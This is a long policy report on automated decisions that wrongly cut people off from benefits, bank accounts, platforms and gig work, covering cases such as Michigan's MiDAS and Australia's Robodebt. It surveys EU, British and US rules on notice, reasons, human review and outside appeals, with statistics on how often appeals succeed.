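In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system automatically looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent claimants questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud and began collecting money from them. It ran without human backup until August 7, 2015, and reopened cases from as far back as 2007, Government Technology reported.

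One of its methods spread a person's income evenly over a quarter. Suppose a worker earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other seven weeks. Averaging gives about $462 for every week, so the worker seems to have hidden income in the seven weeks after losing the job.

The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally provided false information, and offered reasons such as "I needed the money". According to a lawsuit by claimants, it didn't explain what had raised the suspicion. Claimants had ten days to answer, and the software treated silence as fraud. The agency sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using years earlier. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collected by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds.

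MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a review of some of them found that 93% of the accusations were false, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) puts the number of cases reviewed at about 22,000. Judges who heard appeals reached similar results, upholding only 8% of the agency's misrepresentation findings, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016).

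The agency later reviewed more than 62,000 cases that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). According to testimony to the Maryland General Assembly, the algorithm decided 40,195 cases alone and got 85% of them wrong. If these were part of the same review, a person played some part in the other 22,000 or so cases, and roughly 45% of those were wrong too. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but not enough to make the decisions reliable.

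The claimants' federal lawsuit shows how hard it can be to hold officials responsible. In 2019 a federal appeals court let the case proceed, because *Goldberg* had long required a hearing before the state stopped someone's benefits. By the time the Sixth Circuit decided *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a lower court had refused to let the claimants sue as a class, and only four remained. None of them had been receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. Michigan had denied them new benefits or taken their wages or tax refunds months or years later, after sending notices that gave them 30 days to protest.

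The court gave the last two supervisors in the case qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. One of the three judges dissented in part. The outcome depended on people's formal right to appeal, although the original complaint alleged that most of them learned of the accusation after the 30 days to appeal had passed. The claims about how the agency delivered its notices were no longer part of the appeal.

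Claimants did better in state court, where they sued the agency itself. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could seek damages for violations of the state constitution's due process clause. The case settled for $20 million after nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), and the claimants got back more than the state had falsely said they owed.

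Michigan has since had the opposite problem of withholding money without reaching a decision. By December 2022, the agency had not paid claims connected to nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to an audit covered by Michigan Capitol Confidential. Many of these were probably fake claims from the pandemic, but genuine claimants in the backlog had no fraud finding to appeal.

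The state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, Bridge Michigan reported. The state also now uses AI to help process food benefit applications. *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether applicants have the same constitutional protection.

### Idaho, Australia and Britain

Idaho's Medicaid programme used a formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. A person who learns only that their budget is lower can't tell whether the state made a factual mistake, changed its policy or mistyped a number.

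The case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced Idaho to disclose how the formula worked. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the cuts because the notices did not adequately explain them. The next year the trial judge found the formula so unreliable that it violated due process. Its developers had discarded about two thirds of their records as incomplete or unbelievable. The state agreed in a settlement to build a new system for about 4,000 people. Disclosure allowed the claimants' experts to find faults that no individual hearing would have revealed.

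Australia's Robodebt scheme, fully launched in 2016, repeated Michigan's averaging error on a much larger scale. It divided a person's annual income from tax records into equal fortnightly amounts and compared them with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. If the figures differed, the person had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

The legal objection was more basic than in Michigan because Australian law didn't allow the government to create a debt from averaged income alone. The government conceded this in court in 2019, when a former student, Deanna Amato, challenged her debt. It had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected around A$751 million. It refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry,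 concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

Robodebt claimants needed someone to ask whether the agency had the legal power to raise the debts at all. Even with better hearings, their cases would have been handled as hundreds of thousands of separate disputes about payslips.

In Britain, a rule like the one in *Goldberg* would have made it harder for HMRC to suspend child benefit by mistake. HMRC stopped the payments first and then asked parents to prove they still lived in the country. If it had written to them first, a mother who had cancelled her holiday could have said so while she was still receiving the money. After the errors became public, HMRC promised to give families a month to respond before it suspended payments.

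### Technological due process

The law professor Danielle Citron described this kind of failure five years before MiDAS began. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), she argued that automation blurs two tasks that US law handles separately. Agencies usually consult the public when they make a general rule, and give people a hearing when they apply it to an individual. A programmer who translates policy into code can change the rule without consulting the public, and the software then applies it without a hearing. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system.

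Citron proposed that software keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind every decision, so that a notice can explain them. She said officials who hear appeals should learn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer, and should explain in detail why they relied on that answer. She also wanted agencies to publish and test their code, and to avoid automating decisions that require discretion. By that last principle, Michigan should not have let MiDAS decide who had committed fraud, because fraud depends on the person's intent.

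She also saw a weakness in the *Mathews* test. A judge who weighs one person's loss against the cost of examining the software may find the examination too expensive, but finding one error can correct thousands of decisions, as it did in Idaho.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that publishing source code may achieve little, because even experts often can't tell from it how a program will behave, and that disclosure can help people cheat. They proposed cryptographic methods by which an agency could prove that it had applied the same rule to everyone without revealing the rule. This would catch favouritism, but it would not by itself have helped in Michigan, where the software applied a bad rule consistently.

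Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, in *Regulating by Robot* (2017), were more optimistic about existing law. *Mathews* is largely about accuracy, so an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials should be able to satisfy it. This is fair, and human caseworkers also make many errors. But the argument assumes that the agency measures accuracy before it relies on the system, and Michigan measured it only after tens of thousands of accusations.

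Citron later went further, arguing with Ryan Calo in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021) that better procedures can't fix every system. Legislatures and courts trust agencies because of their expertise, and an agency undermines the reason for that trust if it hands decisions to software that its own staff don't understand. On this view, an agency should have to justify automating a decision before doing so.

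### Where the Constitution stops

The Crafts could rely on the Constitution because the city of Memphis owned their utility, but Catherine Jackson could not, because the Pennsylvania electricity company that cut her off was private. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company Brief for the Petitioner*, her lawyers argued that the state had approved and encouraged the company's practices and had delegated its own responsibilities to it. The Supreme Court rejected her claim in 1974, holding that neither heavy regulation nor a monopoly made the company part of the state.

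State permission doesn't turn a private company's decision into government action either. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), private insurers had withheld payments for injured workers' medical treatment while reviewers considered whether the treatment was necessary. Pennsylvania law expressly allowed this, but the Court held that the insurers had made the decision themselves. A bank that freezes an account because a statute permits it could make the same argument.

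Courts have applied similar reasoning to online platforms. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that YouTube was not a state actor, even though it runs one of the main places where people speak in public. That case concerned free speech, but the due process clause also applies only to state actors. A user might have a better chance by proving that officials had forced a platform to impose a ban, but this is difficult without access to communications between the officials and the platform.

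Companies that do the government's work may be an exception. A judge has let Bank of America's cardholders argue that the bank was acting for California when it froze their benefits, and claims against two of the contractors behind MiDAS were still pending when the Sixth Circuit ruled in 2023. But although a state must offer a hearing before it stops a welfare payment, a private bank that freezes the same money after it arrives usually has no constitutional duty to offer one, even afterwards.

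## What must a private company do before it cuts someone off?

Constitutional rules rarely bind private companies, so their customers depend on statutes and on how judges interpret contracts. Protection varies by country and type of account.

| Who loses the account | Reasons | Chance to respond first | Human decision | Outside appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media user in the EU | Yes, if the ban is about their posts | Not under EU law | When they complain | Yes, but not binding |
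| App worker in the EU | Yes, once national law is in place | No general right | Yes, once national law is in place | Courts |
| Bank customer in Britain whose account is closing | Yes, for contracts made since April 2026 | 90 days' notice, for the same contracts | On request, if software decided alone | Ombudsman, binding on the bank |
| Credit card holder in the US | Yes | No | No | Courts or arbitration |
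| Current account holder in the US | Often none | No | No | Courts or arbitration |
| App worker in Seattle | Yes | 14 days' notice in most cases | When they challenge the decision | City agency or courts |

### Notice and reasons

The broadest duty to explain a ban comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which EUR-Lex lists as in force (*Digital Services Act*, 2022). Article 17 of the DSA, as adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, covers hosting services, meaning companies that store material for their users. A company that suspends an account or stops paying a user must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" no later than the day the restriction starts. The statement must set out the facts, the law or contract term applied, whether the company used software to find the material or make the decision, and how to contest the result. Companies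 don't have to give this statement to people who spread deceptive advertising in bulk.

When Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost her 20-year-old Facebook profile, Meta told her only that the account "doesn't follow our rules". If she had lived in Berlin and lost it over a post, that message would almost certainly have broken Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, because it included no facts and no specific rule.

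But Article 17 applies only when the company objects to information that the user provided, so it covers a ban over a photograph much more clearly than a lockout over suspicious logins. Google suspected that Noah Dunnagan's account belonged to a group created by bots, and could argue that its suspicion had nothing to do with anything he posted or stored. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that a Hungarian body that hears DSA disputes refused cases about accounts suspended after hacking because it could find no separate decision to review. Victims of hacking may therefore have fewer rights under the DSA than people who posted something forbidden.

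The duty also covers milder restrictions. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, posted an article criticising an EU plan to detect child abuse material. X's software associated the post with child exploitation, and X made his account harder to find without telling him. When he asked what had happened, X sent vague standard replies. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in *Mekić v. X* that the company had broken its duties under the DSA to give reasons and to provide a useful point of contact. In a parallel case under privacy law, the court also ordered X to explain the automated decision.

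The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation when software alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet gave her only a limited explanation, citing trade secrecy, according to Inventa's *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring*.

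The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) sided with her in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). The company had to explain its reasoning well enough for her to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). It didn't have to hand over its algorithm, which would have helped her very little. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. A bank could explain a freeze the same way, for example by telling a landlord that the software would not have frozen the account if fewer strangers had paid into it.

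Under EU payment law, a bank that blocks a card must tell the customer why, before the block if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards, unless an explanation would compromise security or break another law. It must lift the block once the reason for it no longer applies. British law has similar rules. Both sets of rules cover cards and other means of payment, so they don't clearly apply when a bank freezes a whole account.

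Britain has also strengthened its rules on closing accounts, partly because of a political row in 2023 over the bank Coutts closing Nigel Farage's account. For contracts made on or after April 28, 2026, a bank must generally give 90 days' notice and a sufficiently specific explanation, and tell the customer how to complain. Older contracts usually require only two months' notice and no reason, so most existing customers gained nothing at first. A bank can still act faster if it suspects serious crime, and it must not reveal a confidential report of money laundering. The rules don't cover account freezes.

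In the United States, the clearest duty to give reasons is in credit law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act uses "adverse action" more narrowly than this report does, for decisions such as refusing a loan, closing a credit card account or worsening one customer's terms. The lender must generally notify the person within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the person failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. But the law doesn't count most action over missed payments or inactivity as adverse, and it doesn't normally protect current accounts, because they hold the customer's own money rather than a loan.

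The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers current accounts too, but only when a company relies on a report from an outside agency. Banks often check new customers against ChexSystems, an agency that keeps records of closed and misused accounts. A bank that turns someone away because of such a report must name the agency and tell the person that they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The agency then usually has 30 days to investigate, which can help the person stop a wrong entry from counting against them at other banks. These protections don't apply when a bank freezes an account because of its own records, as many automated systems do.

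### A hearing before the act

People rarely have a right to give their side before a company acts against them. The main exception for social media users comes from two German cases, which began when Facebook deleted posts attacking migrants in 2018 and temporarily blocked the people who wrote them. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled Facebook's terms invalid because they provided no fair procedure.

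The court held that Facebook could delete a post and tell the user afterwards. Before blocking an account, however, it had to tell the user what it planned, give the reason, let the user respond and then decide again. Facebook could skip this advance hearing in narrow exceptional cases, but it had to define them in its terms. Because its terms guaranteed none of this, Facebook had to restore the posts, whether or not they broke its rules on hate speech.

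The ruling suits disputes about what someone wrote, since the post will still be there after a few days of argument. Giving a thief the same warning before locking a hijacked account would be dangerous, so an exception presumably makes sense there. It is also unclear how much of the ruling still applies under the DSA, which harmonises the rules across the EU and doesn't require a hearing before a ban.

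The DSA does require a warning in one situation. Under Article 23, a platform must suspend users who frequently post obviously illegal material, but only for a reasonable time and after warning them. It must assess each case individually, considering how many illegal items the person posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, where possible, what the person intended. A platform that only counted strikes would ignore most of these factors. But Article 23 concerns these compulsory suspensions, and it doesn't clearly stop a platform from banning someone without warning for a single breach of its own terms.

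Business users get more time. The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation generally requires a marketplace to give a seller 30 days' notice, with reasons, before ending its whole service to them, with exceptions for repeated violations and legal duties. This gives a small shop some chance to sell its stock elsewhere. A marketplace can suspend a seller without advance notice if it gives its reasons when it acts, and the seller can then dispute the facts through the marketplace's complaints system.

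The European Commission has proposed repealing this regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. A compromise that national governments discussed in April 2026 would keep the rules on suspensions and complaints only until the end of 2032, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The Commission's proposal set the same end date for these rules. The DSA would still cover many sellers, but it doesn't require 30 days' notice.

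A Seattle law in force since January 2025 requires companies such as Uber and Instacart to give app workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them. The company must have a reasonable policy, investigate fairly and show the worker the records it relied on. It can deactivate a worker immediately for "egregious misconduct", which includes endangering people and deliberately causing economic harm. Many fraud accusations could fall under this exception, so workers flagged by fraud software may get the least warning. Until June 2027, the city can enforce only the required procedures. After that, it can also examine whether a deactivation was justified. Colorado and Minnesota also require ride-hailing companies to tell drivers why they are being deactivated and give them a way to contest it.

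Under US consumer-report law, an employer that plans to reject or dismiss someone because of a background check must first give them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. If the report includes the criminal record of someone else with the same name, they can point this out before they lose the job. Courts have disagreed about whether this also protects independent contractors, which is how most app companies classify their workers.

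California judges have developed a more general rule, called fair procedure. In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Insurance Co.* (2000), an insurer removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from its lists of preferred doctors. He had to tell other insurers, which then dropped him too, and he said this ruined his practice. His contract allowed the insurer to remove him at any time without giving a reason. The California Supreme Court held 4–3 that the insurer still had to treat him fairly if it had enough power to significantly impair an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise.

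Fair procedure requires much less than a trial. In *Boermeester v. Carry* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a private university had to tell a student what he was accused of and let him respond, but didn't have to let him cross-examine witnesses at a live hearing. An online marketplace could easily give its users the same notice and chance to respond.

A seller who depends on one dominant marketplace is in much the same position as Potvin. But the California Supreme Court has never applied the doctrine to an online account, and a seller would have to prove both the marketplace's power and the economic damage. Most people who lose a personal email account couldn't prove both, however much the account meant to them.

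### A human decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A freeze on someone's wages would almost certainly have such an effect, but a two-minute delay to a card payment probably would not.

The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the underlying data, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the inputs and their weights secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

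The CJEU (2023) rejected this defence. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a consumer's loan application when the score was low. It also warned that if scoring didn't count as a decision, people would be left without an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe them one and the bank didn't know how the score worked.

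Many banks and shops also buy fraud scores from outside companies. If a bank or shop freezes nearly every account above a certain score, then by the same reasoning the company that sells the scores may be making automated decisions, even if an employee confirms each freeze.

The CJEU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a person doesn't have to object for it to apply. Its three exceptions let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law has to provide suitable safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise, so Article 22 doesn't stop banks from freezing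 suspicious payments automatically. In most cases, it gives the customer access to a human only after the freeze.

In cases decided in April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how much that human has to do. Drivers from Britain and elsewhere had sued Uber and its rival Ola in the Netherlands, where the companies handled the drivers' data. Uber had deactivated several of the drivers for alleged fraud. It said a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the software's findings, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021.

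The appeal court considered Uber's review little more than symbolic, because Uber hadn't shown what qualifications its reviewers had and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them. It therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions, which meant that Uber had to explain them. Six months later, the district court found that Uber still hadn't explained enough and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. In the Ola case, the appeal court ordered the company to explain how it used drivers' earnings profiles and the scores that estimated their probability of fraud.

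This is a better test than whether an employee took part. Wells Fargo's software flagged accounts "for employee review" too, and the bank still froze more than a million customers' accounts. Under the Dutch approach, a court would ask what those employees had examined, whether they knew enough to disagree with the software, and whether they had heard from the customer.

The Commission wants to loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the proposal would move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. National governments dropped the change from their first compromise text, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an analysis by the digital rights network EDRi. They reconsidered it in April 2026, when a new draft kept the ban and its three exceptions but clarified in the preamble that a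 company could treat automation as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

That change would matter even though it is in the preamble. A human could nearly always have made the decision, only more slowly, so the contract exception rarely applies if "necessary" is read strictly. On the looser reading, a bank could argue that it needs automatic freezes to run accounts safely at a reasonable cost, but it would still have to offer human review afterwards.

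None of this is law yet. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks could begin (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

Britain has already gone further, replacing its version of Article 22 in February 2026 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must still tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a human to intervene. Under the Act, a decision counts as automated unless a human had "meaningful" involvement in it. A British customer whose account is frozen therefore still has many of the rights that applied after a freeze before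 the reform, but the bank no longer has to fit its software into one of three exceptions.

The DSA lets software ban a user with no human involvement, but under Article 20 the platform must give the user at least six months to complain through a free system. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". If the complaint shows that the user didn't deserve the ban, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Ault learned within minutes that Meta had closed her case, which would be hard to reconcile with Article 20 if no employee had looked at it.

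But "supervision" is vague. One employee might claim to supervise thousands of refusals by checking a sample of them. The rule against purely automated decisions suggests that this isn't enough, because software would still have decided most of the cases alone. Article 20 also doesn't require platforms to keep the user's data while a complaint is possible. If a platform deleted everything after 30 days and then reversed an account ban in month five, it would have nothing left to restore. And platforms run by small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff, don't have to offer the complaints system.

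App workers are due to get the strictest rule. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to "restrict, suspend or terminate" a worker's account, as quoted by the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Unlike the GDPR, the directive requires human involvement before the worker is cut off. The platform must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. People who oversee its software need the training and authority to overrule it.

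Governments had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive*. In August, Szabová (2026) described progress across the EU as slow and expected the main Czech rules to start on January 1, 2027, in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it, so a rider in a country that missed the deadline must still rely on the GDPR.

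A rule that a human must decide first could also let a dangerous driver keep working for a few hours if nobody is on duty. A company can avoid this by keeping enough trained staff available, as a bank does for lost cards.

The EU's AI Act adds little protection for bank customers. It puts extra duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as human oversight, record-keeping, telling people that a system is involved and explaining certain decisions. The list of high-risk uses includes software that judges whether someone can repay a loan, but that entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud. A bank therefore has more duties under the Act when it uses AI to turn down a loan than when it uses AI to freeze a customer's wages over suspected fraud.

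The exemption exists because banks have to catch fraud and lawmakers didn't want to slow them down. But it depends on the software's purpose, not its effect on people, so it treats a system that closes accounts the same as one that holds a payment for an hour. Other fraud software may still be on the list. The Act covers AI that helps governments revoke essential benefits and AI that companies use to end working relationships, which could include software used to deactivate app workers. Ordinary social media moderation isn't listed.

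These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but a provisional agreement between Parliament and the national governments moves the start for these uses to December 2027. The two sides reached the agreement on May 7, and Parliament adopted its position on June 16, according to Digital Policy Alert. The governments had promised to accept Parliament's version if it matched the deal, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported.

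The United States has no general federal right to a human decision. California's privacy rules come closest. From January 1, 2027, they will require many larger businesses that let software make significant decisions, including those about jobs and financial services, to offer people an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human. But the state's privacy law exempts much of the data banks hold because federal law already covers it. In Seattle, when a worker who has been cut off challenges the decision, someone with the power to reinstate them must certify the company's answer.

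### An outside appeal

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets EU users take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. National regulators certify these bodies, which must be financially independent of both sides and can't pay their members according to who wins. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. A user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

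A platform must deal with the bodies in good faith, but it may refuse to follow their decisions, and how often platforms comply varies a great deal. The bodies have 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases. That may be soon enough to save a photo archive, but it is too slow for a shop that sells mainly through Instagram. Users can go to court at any stage, and a well-reasoned decision from one of these bodies could help them there.

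British bank customers, including small businesses, have a stronger remedy. If a bank rejects their complaint or doesn't answer in time, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order the bank to put things right and pay compensation, and its decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. It handles complaints about freezes as well as closures, which partly makes up for the limits of the new notice rules.

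Someone who relies on the GDPR can complain to the national data protection authority and challenge its decision in court. The CJEU has confirmed that the court can then examine the whole case, not just whether the authority followed its procedures. But this process can take years. OQ complained about SCHUFA in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023. The case then still had to go back to the German court.

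American customers usually have to sue or go to arbitration, a private process in which someone other than a judge decides the dispute. Many companies' contracts require arbitration and prohibit customers from combining their claims. Someone who has lost a few hundred dollars will rarely find it worthwhile to pursue a claim alone. Regulators can act against unfair practices, as they did over Bank of America's freezes, but a customer can't make them take a case.

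### What companies say against these duties

Companies argue first that the customer agreed to the terms. A shop can normally choose its customers, and a user who dislikes X's rules can go elsewhere. American courts have often accepted this. When Twitter permanently banned the Canadian writer Meghan Murphy in 2018, she argued that it had changed its rules without the notice it had promised. A California appeal court rejected her claims in 2021, mainly because of Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many lawsuits over what they publish or remove. The court also pointed out that Twitter's terms let it suspend accounts for any reason or none.

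European judges have been much less willing to enforce such terms. In the Mekić case, the Amsterdam court held that X's right to restrict a paying user's access whenever it liked was unfair under consumer law. The German court agreed that Facebook could set stricter rules than the criminal law does, because Facebook also has constitutional rights as a business. But German judges read contracts in light of both sides' constitutional rights, and the court held that the user's freedom of expression was enough to require Facebook to give the user a hearing. An American judge can't easily reason this way, but the court in *Potvin* reached a similar result by relying on the insurer's economic power.

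Platforms also claim an editorial right to choose what they publish, as a newspaper does. The U.S. Supreme Court supported much of this argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted moderation and required platforms to explain their decisions to individual users. The Court sent the cases back without striking down the explanation requirements, and told the lower courts to ask whether giving so many explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression. A duty to write a detailed justification for each of a billion deleted comments might be such a burden. A duty to give a short reason for each closed account would be easier to defend, since platforms close far fewer accounts than they delete comments and the person loses much more.

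Companies that don't publish anything also have a weak claim to editorial rights. Uber and Instacart challenged Seattle's law partly on free-speech grounds, but in December 2024 a federal judge refused to block it, treating deactivation as conduct rather than speech. A bank that freezes an account would have an even weaker free-speech argument.

The most practical objection to explaining a decision is that explanations help criminals. If a bank reveals that it flags transfers above £900 to new recipients, a thief will send £899. Judges have generally accepted this concern, but not as a reason to withhold any explanation. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the company could show protected information to the authority or court, which would weigh its secrets against the customer's right to an explanation. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*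 describes this as a closed hearing. The Amsterdam appeal court likewise refused to let Uber use trade secrecy to withhold the basic reasons for ending a driver's work.

A bank can usually explain a freeze without revealing the threshold that triggered it. It could tell the customer which payment caused the concern, what it suspects and which documents would help. This would reveal little to a thief, who already knows which payment they made. If even naming the payment would reveal a police investigation, the law could require the bank to give its reasons to an ombudsman or judge who is allowed to see them, so that someone outside the bank can check the freeze while the customer waits.

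## Do appeals and human review correct the mistakes?

Appeals reverse many decisions about posts. It is harder to tell whether they restore accounts as often, because most published figures combine posts and accounts. The best figures come from the European Union, where users have a legal right to complain to the platform and then to an outside body.

In two years, EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Few of these reversals would have happened if users had needed to sue. The total covers everything from hidden comments to closed accounts, and the Commission gives no separate figure for accounts.

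The reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that a platform overturns, varies widely. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints with a published outcome.

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not published |
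| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 510,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 430,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 130,000 | 11.8% |

These figures also combine posts, products and accounts. A marketplace might remove a product because a safety certificate is missing and restore it once the seller sends one, which would count as a reversal even if the removal was reasonable. YouTube's low rate could mean that its first decisions are good or that its reviewers are hard to persuade. Rates also depend on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Tumblr's owner, Automattic, approved 42% of users' appeals in the same period, but the rate would be 47% without duplicates, which made up 10% of the appeals.

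Users took only 14,989 disputes to outside bodies in that half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided. The outside bodies ruled against the platforms in 85.5% of the cases they decided. In the first half of 2025, the Commission counted just over 1,800 outside disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and the platforms lost 52% of the closed cases. The loss rate more likely rose because outside bodies began to rule for users whenever a platform failed to send the evidence than because moderation became that much worse within a few months.

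### Appeals Centre Europe

Appeals Centre Europe, a non-profit body in Dublin, began taking cases about suspended accounts in June 2025. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* gives separate figures for these cases. The centre had received more than 14,000 by March 2026, of which more than 5,000 were within its remit. For each of those, it asked the platform for the last post that had supposedly broken the rules.

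The Centre received the material and reached a decision in fewer than 150 cases. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases about Facebook and Instagram. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. In some cases they argued that the law on outside disputes didn't cover bans for repeated violations, which the Centre says is wrong. If a platform really can't find the post that led to a ban, its own staff would also struggle to review the ban properly.

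When a platform sends nothing for 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. It did this in 7,378 of its roughly 10,300 total decisions, mostly in suspension cases. A default decision doesn't show whether the user deserved the suspension.

Where the Centre did see the evidence for a suspension, it overturned 35% of the bans. One user in the Netherlands had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment, and the Centre agreed with TikTok that this incited violence. In a Romanian case, it found that the post TikTok had treated as hate speech didn't degrade anyone from a protected group.

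Appeals Centre Europe said in its previous report, *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025*, that it had overturned more than 90% of suspensions, but many of those were default decisions. The 35% figure is a better estimate of how often the bans were wrong, but still a poor one, because the platforms may have found it easiest to send evidence in cases where the violation was obvious, and a different 150 cases could have given a very different result.

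In its first report, the Centre complained that YouTube had sent it no content. A YouTube spokesperson replied that the company couldn't hand over users' data because the Centre lacked adequate privacy protections, according to Black Belt News Network. The concern is reasonable, since a suspended account can contain other people's messages and photographs. But the Centre asks for one post, at the request of the person who wrote it, and a contract can set out how to protect it.

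YouTube and the Centre have since signed such an agreement, and YouTube has sent its first material. But the Centre requested more than 850 items from Google between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Privacy may explain the original refusal, but it doesn't easily explain why the Centre received so few items.

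The same update reports that Meta shares evidence about suspensions somewhat more often, and that the Centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could examine, up from 59% in the previous report. The Centre had started to hear many complaints about scams that platforms had left up, and it found that the content broke the rules in 86% of more than 1,000 such cases, according to Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud*. The higher overturn rate therefore isn't evidence that wrongful bans became more common.

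### Whether the accounts came back

The rulings don't bind the platforms, and the Centre doesn't receive consistent data on whether the platforms comply. TikTok restored the Romanian user's account, but for most of the thousands of people who won by default, nobody outside the platform knows what happened.

User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, tracks this more closely. Eder and colleagues, some of whom work there, report that TikTok handled content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta in about 13%. Users got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and fewer than 7% of Meta cases. The figures cover posts as well as accounts, but the gap suggests that a user's chances depend more on the platform's willingness to cooperate than on the strength of the case.

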